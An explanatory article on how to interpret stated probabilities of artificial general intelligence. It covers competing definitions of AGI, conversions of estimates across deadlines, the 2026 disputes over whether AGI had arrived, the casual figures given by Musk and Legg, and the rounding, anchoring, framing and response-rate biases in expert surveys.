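# Estimating the probability of artificial general intelligence, and informal figures such as 0.1

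## What does "a 0.1 chance of general AI" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, traces the term to a group of researchers in the 1990s who still hoped to build thinking machines when the field was at a low point. The leading AI companies have since made building AGI their goal. Scientists, executives, professional forecasters and people in ordinary conversation now estimate the chance that someone will succeed, often as a round number such as 10 percent, or 0.1.

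A figure such as 0.1 is a subjective probability, a measure from 0 to 1 of how strongly a person believes something, given what they know.

### Probability as degree of belief

A 0.1 chance of AGI expresses a person's degree of belief that AGI will arrive. Many familiar probabilities describe frequencies instead. Over a thousand rolls, for example, each face of a fair ten-sided die comes up about a tenth of the time. AGI's arrival has no such frequency because it happens once or not at all. Two people with different information can hold different probabilities for it without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

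Someone who gives AGI a 0.1 chance is as confident that it will be developed as they would be of drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten. They should also consider 10 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if AGI is developed. The urn is the better test, because a ticket that pays out decades from now is worth less today, and nobody knows what a dollar would buy in an economy with AGI.

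A 0.1 chance of general AI can also be written as 10 percent, 1 in 10, or odds of 1 to 9. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, here 0.1 to 0.9. Odds of 1 to 10 would therefore mean a slightly lower chance, about 9 percent. Confusing 0.1 with 0.1 percent is a larger error, since 0.1 percent is 1 in 1,000.

A belief of 0.1 is compatible with either outcome, so a single result is weak evidence of whether the number was a good one. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10 percent chance happens. Calibration can be judged only across many forecasts whose outcomes are known. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), points out that AGI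 forecasting lacks such a record.

### The event, the deadline and the conditions

"A 0.1 chance of general AI" cannot turn out right or wrong until the speaker defines the event, gives a date by which it must happen, and states the conditions they take for granted.

People use three claims about AGI almost interchangeably. "This model will be AGI" is about one system, and it is false if that system falls short, even if a rival company's system qualifies a month later. "AGI by 2030" covers every system anyone builds before the deadline, and "AGI ever" has no deadline. If the model is due before 2030, each claim implies the next, so a consistent person must give each one at least as high a probability as the one before. Someone might reasonably assign 0.01 to the first, 0.1 to the second and 0.9 to the third.

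The same 0.1 reflects a different outlook in each case. For a particular forthcoming model, it is a bold estimate. Someone who gave 0.1 to each of the next five models, and treated them as independent, would have to accept a 41 percent chance that at least one qualifies. For AGI by 2030, it is a moderate estimate, at least compared with the forecasts of some company heads. For AGI ever, it is deeply sceptical, because it implies a 90 percent chance that no one will ever build it.

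The conditions attached to a probability are easier to overlook. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. In the question about human-level AI, it told them to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. The answers are therefore conditional probabilities, meaning that they give the chance of human-level AI if that assumption holds. Suppose a respondent answers 50 percent but also sees a 10 percent chance of a war or collapse that would rule out human-level AI. The respondent's overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent. The adjustment grows with the chance of disruption, so it matters more for distant dates. People who informally say "10 percent" rarely say whether the figure allows for war, regulation or an agreed pause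 in development.

### Four definitions of the event

AI Impacts asked about two versions of human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that machines working without human help can do any task to a higher standard than people, and at a lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that, whatever the occupation, someone could build machines that do the whole job better than the people now in it, and for less money.

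The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out a more recent definition from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments). According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg uses a lower threshold, "minimal AGI", meaning an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

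| Term | What the machine must be able to do | Human standard | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, unaided, ignoring those where being human is itself an advantage | Human workers | Cheaper than people |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than people |
| LEAP's AGI | At least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | A professional at the 90th percentile, at 2025 performance | Up to five times the cost of human labor |
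| Minimal AGI | The cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | A typical person | None stated |

Minimal AGI is in most respects the easiest standard to meet. A typical person cannot draft a merger agreement or read a brain scan, so a system could qualify while performing poorly at law and radiology. LEAP's version requires the system to outperform at least 90% of professionals in every desk-based occupation. The paper *A Definition of AGI* sets a standard between these two, requiring the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured against a standard psychological theory of human cognitive abilities.

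The order is not strict, however. LEAP's definition allows a system to fail a tenth of tasks, while Legg's proposed test requires it to manage all typical human cognitive tasks. To pass Legg's test, the system must also have no weak point that teams of people can find after months of searching with full access to its internal details. A machine that excelled at paid work but failed some everyday puzzles could meet LEAP's standard and fail Legg's.

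HLMI is harder to achieve than either, mainly because "every task" includes physical ones. A machine that wrote flawless software would not count until other machines could also fix pipes and lift patients for less than a human wage. HLMI is easier than LEAP's AGI in one way, because it only has to be feasible, while LEAP requires a commercially available system. A system that a laboratory kept to itself could therefore count as HLMI.

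The researchers in the survey dated FAOL 69 years later than HLMI, which is odd. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. On that reading, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Sarma and colleagues say that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. (Language models drafted their text and human researchers checked it.) The survey's wording does not support this explanation, because the phrase "could be built" refers to what is possible, not to what employers have bought.

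A single source or person may also use more than one definition of AGI. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's article describes LEAP's AGI as a system that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile. Legg distinguishes minimal AGI from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including inventing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. He gave a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. If his 50 percent is quoted as the chance of "AGI", readers could take it to mean full AGI and expect that several years earlier than he does.

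In an earlier post, Legg said that by AGI he meant "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, objected in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that this "dramatically moves the goal posts" from how the two of them had discussed the term in public a year before. His objection matters when comparing forecasts over time, because if the definition becomes easier to meet while the estimated probability rises, part of the rise comes from the change in definition.

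### Forecasts over time

A probability with a deadline is one point on a cumulative forecast, a curve that shows the chance that the event will have happened by each year. The curve never falls, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050.

Forecasters usually give three years to summarise when they expect AGI to arrive. They see a 10 percent chance that AGI will exist by the first year, a 50 percent chance by the second, called the median, and a 90 percent chance by the third. These years can be far apart, so a person can say both "10 percent by 2030" and "probably around 2050" without contradicting themselves.

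AI Impacts built its curves from three points per person. Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of the event, and the other half gave their probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The group then fitted a smooth curve, the cumulative form of the gamma distribution, to each person's points and averaged the curves. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it may not pass exactly through all three points. It also climbs toward 100 percent, so it can't represent a respondent's belief that the event may never happen.

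LEAP dealt with that possibility separately. It asked experts how likely AGI was to exist before 2100 and, if it did, in which year it would first exist. The median answers were 80 percent and 2050. Because the second answer assumes that AGI will exist before 2100, the overall probability of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, rather than 50 percent. This figure is approximate because the medians come from two separate questions.

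A casual figure usually comes with one date or none, and to compare it with a forecast for another date one needs a way to convert. The simplest uses a hazard rate: the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose a person gives AGI a 10 percent chance within four years, say from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, and suppose the yearly rate, *h*, stays the same throughout. The chance of getting through all four years without AGI is then 90 percent:

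(1 − *h*)⁴ = 0.9, so *h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/4) ≈ 0.026

This comes to about 2.6 percent a year. Over 24 years, to the end of 2050, the world would have to get through six such four-year periods without AGI, each with a probability of 0.9:

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

The same belief thus implies a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2030 and about a 47 percent chance by 2050. The 2050 figure is less than six times 10 percent because each later period's 10 percent chance applies only if AGI has not already arrived. At this rate, the probability reaches 50 percent after about 26 years and 90 percent after about 87.

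Converting a probability to a yearly rate shows how modest or bold it is. A 50 percent chance within two years, roughly what Legg gave for minimal AGI, implies a yearly rate of 29 percent, about eleven times the rate in the example. The conversion also shows that the probability of AGI by a fixed date should fall as time passes without it. If 2027 passes without AGI and the person learns nothing else, three years remain before the deadline, and the 10 percent should fall to about 7.6 percent. This alone makes a figure hard to interpret without the date it was given.

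Few forecasters believe in a constant rate. Someone who expects spending on AI to peak soon will put more probability in the next few years and less afterwards, and might say 10 percent by 2030 and only 20 percent by 2050. Someone who thinks a key idea is missing may put less in the next few years and more afterwards. The constant rate is useful for comparison, since a person whose two numbers depart from it should be able to explain why the chance in a typical year will rise or fall.

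### Disagreement about whether it has already happened

Forecasters who want a clear answer write resolution criteria, the conditions for deciding whether the forecast event has happened. Casual figures lack these criteria, which became a practical problem in September 2026, when prominent people in the industry disagreed about whether AGI already existed.

On September 3 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, its president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), who quotes these remarks in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that "AGI" has become a marketing term. Brockman went further in an interview, saying that he personally thought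 "we're there", and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence in his statement.

The ARC Prize organisation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which a system must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's overall score depended on the software around it. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, where it carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9 percent in a setup that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. A bet on whether any system would pass 90 percent by a given date would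 have needed to specify which setup counted.

Even a perfect score would not have proved that AGI had been achieved. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. According to the AGI Society, ARC Prize warns against treating a top score on the benchmark as proof of AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

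Google DeepMind's leaders also doubted that AGI had arrived. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis had said in August that AGI was two to three years away (Kanchwala 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). In mid-September Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. He, Hassabis and a Google colleague had just founded the DeepMind Institute. In their opening essay, they reserve the term AGI for a system with every cognitive ability of the human brain, a far stricter standard than minimal AGI. They write that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, though they expect those gaps to close soon (Constantin 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

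Others think AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued in a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig that the language models of the time were already AGI, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He told Musser that generality is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, whereas the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models do. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster.

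Most of this disagreement is about definitions rather than facts. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on every test result and still give "AGI by 2030" probabilities of 1 and 0.1, because one is asking about breadth and the other about efficiency of learning. But Sarma and colleagues find that even when people use the same definition, have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data, they often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

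An agreed way to measure progress toward AGI would help, but Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg, write that no clear framework for doing so exists and that the gap "fuels subjective claims". They propose comparing systems with people one cognitive ability at a time. LEAP's organisers avoid the problem by using a vote. They count AGI as existing once more than half of the panelists agree that the definition has been met. This gives a definite answer, but panelists have to forecast one another's future opinions as well as the technology. Legg's months-long search for weak points tests the machine more directly, but someone would still have to decide which failures are serious enough to count.

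## Where do casual figures such as 10 percent come from?

In October 2025 Elon Musk wrote on X that his estimate of the probability of Grok 5 achieving AGI was "now at 10 percent and rising". Grok 5 was to be the next major model from his company xAI. Landymore quotes the post in *OpenAI Researcher Mocks Elon Musk’s AGI Claim to His Face*. Musk gave no calculation or deadline in it. His number is a casual figure, a probability that someone states in conversation or in a post without a method, a full definition or a record to score it by.

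### Musk's 10 percent for Grok 5

A month earlier, on September 17, 2025, Musk wrote, without giving a number, that xAI "has a chance of reaching AGI" with Grok 5, and that he had never thought so before (TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* reproduces the post). At an investment conference on November 14, he again gave a figure of about 10 percent, although he had described it as "rising" four weeks earlier. He later described the chance as "non-zero", though not high.

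Musk also made a much stronger claim. When someone praised the October post, he replied that Grok 5 "will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI". This is hard to reconcile with the 10 percent figure. If he gave AGI itself 10 percent and was nearly certain of the wider claim, he was giving about 90 percent to a system that is not AGI but that nobody can tell apart from it. He was more probably speaking loosely. In September 2026 a user asked him how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, and he answered that it would be Grok 5, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026).

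Musk's definition has changed too. Landymore notes that in 2024 he described AGI as "smarter than the smartest human", and in 2025 as "capable of doing anything a human with a computer can do". The later standard is lower, because it requires a machine only to match people at work they can do on a computer, not to outthink all of them. It also doesn't specify whether the human is a typical office worker or the best programmer in the world.

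"Rising" makes sense as a description of the past, since Musk had not thought AGI within xAI's reach until that September. It cannot be a forecast. Someone who expects to say 20 percent next month already has reason to say 20 percent now. In probability theory, a person's current figure must equal the average of the figures they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose Musk was waiting for a training result that he thought equally likely to be good or bad, and that he would move to 15 percent after a good result and 5 percent after a bad one. His current figure should then be:

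0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10

He can expect the number to change, but he cannot expect it to go up on average.

By early December 2026 Grok 5 had still not appeared. The company had first aimed for the end of 2025, then the first quarter of 2026. It released five intermediate versions between February and September 2026, from Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.7, and was still testing Grok 4.8 in December. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that on November 10 Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He thought Grok 5 should beat Opus 5.5, perhaps in another two or three months.

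Musk's plans for Grok 5 changed during the delay. In November 2025 he described a system with 6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. In April 2026 he said the company was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he did not say which would become Grok 5. His engineers have also rewritten the training software from scratch, and he plans to add 25 years of data from SpaceX, his rocket company. The 10 percent estimate was originally about one planned system, but it now applies to whichever model Musk decides to call Grok 5. The delay is not evidence against the estimate, because he never gave a date for it.

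### Legg's 65 percent and "AGI 2027"

Shane Legg's latest figure has more of the parts a forecast needs, including a deadline and an event defined by what a typical person can do. In replies in November 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 first at "over 50%" and then at 65 percent. The second answer was far more informative, because "over 50%" could mean anything from 51 percent to near certainty. With about 13 or 14 months left, 65 percent implies a yearly rate of roughly 60 percent, twice the 29 percent that his earlier forecast implied. Readers still cannot tell from the number alone why he chose 65 over 60 or 70.

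The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published on October 8, lists nine predictions for the coming year. The last is "AGI 2027", without a probability. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction doesn't define AGI, and that the only explanation given is that AI is progressing so fast that AGI should arrive in 2027.

This is odd, because Benaich grades his own predictions in public, and fairly strictly. He marked two of his ten predictions from 2025 as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. A prediction with several conditions had to meet all of them. One of the failed predictions was that shopping by AI agents would reach 5 percent of large retailers' online sales. Agents did begin to buy things, but sales fell short of that threshold. No one can mark "AGI 2027" wrong in this way. Lee allows that it may be more a flourish for the report's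 tenth anniversary than a measurement, and that any choice of definition would largely decide the result in advance. That is a fair defence of a slogan, but readers still can't tell whether Benaich meant a probability of 55 percent or 95 percent.

Psychologists and economists have found several habits that lead people to give round numbers when asked about probability. Nobody has studied how Musk, Legg or Benaich arrived at their numbers, so applying these findings to statements about AGI is an inference, and it is stronger for some habits than for others.

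### Rounding, and 50 percent as "I don't know"

In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), the economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari examined answers from the 2006 Health and Retirement Study, which interviews thousands of Americans over 50. Interviewers asked for the percent chance of events such as changes in health or finances. Respondents could give any whole number from 0 to 100, but most kept to multiples of 5, except near the ends of the scale, where they used finer numbers such as 1, 2, 98 and 99. They also chose 50 more often than neighbouring round numbers such as 40 and 60.

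Manski and Molinari then used each person's other answers to estimate how coarsely a given answer was rounded. They treated a 50 as anything from 25 to 75 if the person only ever said 0, 50 or 100, and a 10 as anything from 5 to 15 if the person used other multiples of 10 but nothing finer. If the person also gave answers such as 35, the range for a 10 was narrower, from 7.5 to 12.5. These ranges are assumptions, because Manski and Molinari could not see the beliefs behind the answers. People may round because they have no more exact belief, or because a round number is easier to say.

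Musk gave another round figure in 2024, a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "goes bad". If he habitually rounds to the nearest 10 percent, his 10 percent for Grok 5 could represent any belief from 5 to 15 percent. Legg's 65 percent suggests that he rounds to the nearest 5 percent, which would place his belief between 62.5 and 67.5 percent. However, a few remarks are not enough to establish anyone's rounding habits, and Manski and Molinari had many answers from each person.

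Rounding matters most near zero. Someone who uses only multiples of 10 percent and believes the chance is 3 percent has to choose between 0 and 10 percent. Zero is closer but means "impossible", so a person who wants to avoid saying that may well answer 10 percent, which is more than three times the chance they believe in.

The surplus of answers at 50 has a different cause. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, argued that many people who write "50" are using the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty" to say that they do not know. Answers of 50 were unusually common when respondents filled in a number themselves, but the surplus shrank when they marked their answer on a printed scale from 0 to 100. The scale gives no new information about the event, so some of the original 50s were probably not numerical judgements.

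This habit can badly distort an average when the true chance is small. In a 1997 US survey, 15- and 16-year-olds put their chance of dying within a year at nearly 20 percent on average, while the actual rate was below 0.1 percent. Fischhoff and his colleagues attributed part of the gap to teenagers who answered exactly 50 percent.

A person who calls AGI by 2030 "fifty-fifty" may likewise mean that they don't know. Legg's answers do not fit this explanation well, because someone who says "over 50%" has judged the chance to be better than even.

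### From words to numbers

Musk's "has a chance" became "10 percent" within about a month. People often make a judgement in words first and then look for a number to match it, and studies of verbal probabilities show that the words and numbers match only loosely.

The classic case comes from *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) by Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates. A 1951 intelligence estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility", and a State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

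Kent responded by proposing a fixed scale on which "probable" meant about 75 percent, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant about 7 percent, give or take 5. Musk's 10 percent falls under "almost certainly not" on that scale, but his audience did not take it that way.

Later tests found the same spread. Richards Heuer, another CIA analyst, described an experiment with 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. They read sentences identical except for the expression of probability, and gave a percentage for each. They largely agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about most other expressions. In 2018 Andrew and Michael Mauboussin published a survey in which some 1,700 people put numbers to 23 common words and phrases. For "real possibility", most answers lay between about 20 and 80 percent, about the same range Kent had found among his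 colleagues half a century earlier.

People in these studies were turning someone else's words into probabilities. Doing this with one's own words may be easier, because the speaker knows what they meant. But Kent's colleagues had helped to choose the phrase, and they still disagreed about it by 60 percentage points. Readers of "AGI 2027" have to do the same task with even less information, because it contains no word for probability.

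### Listed options and numbers already heard

The way a question divides up the possibilities also affects the answer. In five studies reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen divided the same range of outcomes into options in different ways. People's probabilities leaned towards an equal share for each option, so splitting one outcome into several raised its total probability. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis, who advise others on how to elicit probabilities, showed it.

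A simple model shows how large the effect could be for AGI. Suppose a person's considered belief is that AGI has a 4 percent chance of arriving in 2027, and that their answer falls halfway between this belief and an equal share. If the question offers two options, "in 2027" and "not in 2027", the equal share is 50 percent and the answer is 27 percent:

0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.27

If the question lists ten options, with 2027 as one of them, the equal share is 10 percent and the answer falls to 7 percent, even though the belief is the same. The halfway point is an assumption made for this example, and the pull toward the equal share would be weaker for someone who follows AI closely.

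As far as anyone knows, nobody gave Musk a list of options before his post, but a person can make one in their head. Someone who thinks of ten companies as roughly equal contenders to build AGI first, and knows little else, will give each one 10 percent.

A number that a person has just heard can also pull their estimate towards it, an effect known as anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune that the researchers had rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that saw 10, and 45 percent in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

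The anchoring result has held up well. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated four anchoring questions in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants and found strong effects. But those questions were about facts, such as the height of Mount Everest, not the probability of a future event.

Public discussion of AGI contains many anchors. Within an hour of Musk's October post, an xAI employee, Aditya Gupta, wrote that he trusted "this forecast of probability". Counting the two men as separate forecasters would mean counting one opinion twice. Other people who gave a figure after reading the post might have moved towards 10 percent without meaning to, and without mentioning Musk. Nobody has measured this effect for AGI, which would require asking similar people for their estimates with and without showing them the post.

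### Percentages and odds

A framing effect is a change in an answer caused by the question's wording or format rather than its content. The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest such effect on answers about AI, which came from the question's format. Surveys of AI researchers also show framing effects, but much smaller ones.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts on various dangers estimated the chance of global disasters. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the design. For comparison, the institute also asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions.

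In a follow-up survey, it asked people from this public sample again in another format. It first showed them ten examples of probabilities. A coin has a 1 in 2 chance of landing tails, a person has a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning over a lifetime, and a newborn has a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of becoming US president. The respondents then completed the phrase "1 in X" for each disaster. The tournament report gives these medians:

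| Group | Format | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | Percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public | Percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public | 1 in X | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

Two percent is 1 in 50, so the public's median for AI-caused extinction was 600,000 times lower in the second format. The first answer makes extinction through AI a risk that any government should plan for, while the second makes it a third as likely as a random newborn becoming president. Many respondents probably had no number in mind and used the question to construct one. This seems more likely than most of them having a settled view that one format captured and the other distorted.

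The institute changed both the answer format and the examples, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the large drop in the answers. Percentages encourage whole numbers between 1 and 99, so 1 percent can feel like the smallest answer short of "never", whereas "1 in X" has no such floor. The examples may also have anchored respondents to small numbers, since some involved chances of one in hundreds of thousands or less. Readers of the announcement disagreed about which mattered more, and one proposed a way to test the two separately. Some respondents would see the lightning and president examples as percentages, and others would answer in the form "1 in X" after seeing only everyday chances, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die.

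An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The employee thought it had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more practised with probabilities. Another reader accepted this but answered that the effect could still be large. If the change of format lowered superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold, the reader argued, the conclusions about risk would be entirely different. The institute did not ask either group the "1 in X" question, so the matter remained open.

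The effect is probably smaller for a figure like Musk's, because people meet 10 percent and 1 in 10 equally often in daily life and can express the figure easily in either format. The effect should be largest for people who think that AGI is very unlikely. Someone who would answer "1 in 10,000" for a particular model may say "1 percent" when asked for a percentage, which makes their estimate appear a hundred times higher.

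An estimate may also partly reflect the person who gives it. In the tournament, participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. They may have shared a bleak but reasoned view of the world, or they may simply have used a higher part of the scale for everything.

### What people use "10 percent" for

So far the question has been how a belief turns into a number. People also choose numbers for their effect on listeners.

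A speaker can say "10 percent" to take a possibility seriously without predicting it. A 10 percent chance of a house fire would alarm any homeowner, but someone who gives AGI a 10 percent chance still expects it not to happen. The figure suits this purpose better than 1 percent, which sounds dismissive, or 50 percent, which sounds like a commitment.

The words around the number can sway listeners in either direction. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun (1999) asked people whether to recommend a medical treatment. Most recommended it when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but far fewer did when this was "quite uncertain", although people assigned the two phrases similar numerical probabilities. Likewise, "at 10 percent and rising" directs attention to success, though "a 90 percent chance of falling short" would have described the same belief.

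A low number is also safe for the speaker. Musk can legitimately say that he saw it coming if Grok 5 turns out to be AGI, or that he gave it only 10 percent if it does not. This does not show that he chose the figure as a hedge.

Promotion is easier to see, because much of it happens after the speaker has made the claim. In September 2025, Musk wrote that xAI "has a chance" of reaching AGI. The Independent's headline was *Elon Musk says the next version of Grok will be AGI*. This turned a modest probability into a flat prediction, and the company's next product gained worldwide attention. Estimates of danger can also promote a company, because they imply that its technology is powerful. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance that AI ‘goes bad’*, observed that Musk was raising billions for xAI when he gave that estimate.

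Musk's estimates may be both honest and useful to his business. He had warned about advanced AI before he launched Grok, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. But his commercial interest gives him a reason to publish hopeful estimates and withhold discouraging ones, so his published figures may be higher than his usual private estimate.

Critics have treated Musk's numbers as casual. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) pressed him to accept a wager on AGI or, if he did not believe his own statements, to admit that they were "little more than off-the-cuff hunches". After the October 2025 post, Gabriel Petersson, a researcher at OpenAI, forecast a "10 percent chance Elon declares he reached AGI a fourth time". Musk called him "pathetic". Landymore points out that Petersson had a commercial interest too, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,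 had promoted GPT-5 that summer as "generally intelligent".

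## What do surveys of experts say, and how much does the wording matter?

Unlike people who offer casual figures, survey respondents all answer the same written question about the same defined event, and the organisers record their answers. But the results still depend heavily on how the question is worded and who answers it.

AI Impacts runs the longest series of these surveys. It questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and late 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts summed up their views in the subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

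At least one forecast did not move earlier between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent in 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The 2023 survey's estimate was 2050, 27 years away. The two figures may come from different calculations, so the difference means little. Both now look far too late, since Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026.

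The effect of wording is easiest to study in the 2023 survey, whose individual answers are public. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed those answers with new code to test how much the published dates depend on the method of analysis.

### Who took part

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts invited people who had published peer-reviewed research in the previous year at any of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). The 2022 survey had covered only two of the conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions, so the wider pool probably does not explain the changes between the two surveys. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person only some of the questions. Of the 2,778 participants, 1,714 answered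 the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about FAOL.

About 15 percent of the people invited took part, which implies about 18,500 invitations. One reader of the lead author's summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), doubted the value of a survey with such a low response rate, because they suspected that researchers who do not worry about AI's risks had ignored the invitation and would have answered differently.

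AI Impacts had anticipated part of this objection. Its *FAQ* on the survey's methods explains that it looked up demographic details for many people who had not responded, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits such as age or country, but less so about opinions. Two researchers of the same age and country may differ in how seriously they take human-level AI, and the one who takes it more seriously has more reason to answer a survey about it.

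A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the respondents give HLMI an average chance of 10 percent by a certain year, and the 85 percent who stayed away would have given it 5 percent. The average for everyone invited would then be:

0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 5% ≈ 5.8%

Nobody knows what the others would have said, and their average could also have been higher.

Forecasts differ between some demographic groups. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, so the date for the whole group depends partly on where its members studied.

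Many respondents seem not to have realised how much they disagreed. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much their view on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44 percent said "not much" and only 10 percent said "a lot". Yet when asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years, at least 15 percent of those answering said zero, while a similar share said 50 percent or more. AI Impacts had seen the same spread a year before, and remarked in *2022 AI expert survey results* that almost every combination of a date and a probability had someone who more or less endorsed it.

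### How thousands of answers become one curve

AI Impacts averages the respondents' fitted curves, which can give a result far from what a typical respondent believes. If nine researchers in ten see no chance of HLMI by a certain year and the tenth is sure of it, the average is 10 percent, although nobody holds that view. The median, or middle answer, is zero.

The real answers show a milder version of this. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the average chance of HLMI within ten years was 18 percent and the median was 10 percent. For FAOL, the average was 6 percent and the median was zero. A minority with high expectations therefore strongly influences the early part of each curve, which is where the published "10 percent year" comes from.

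Averaging the years instead would not work, because a few people gave enormous numbers. When AI Impacts asked how many years it would take for FAOL to have a 10 percent chance of happening, the median answer was 40 years, but the average was about 508,000.

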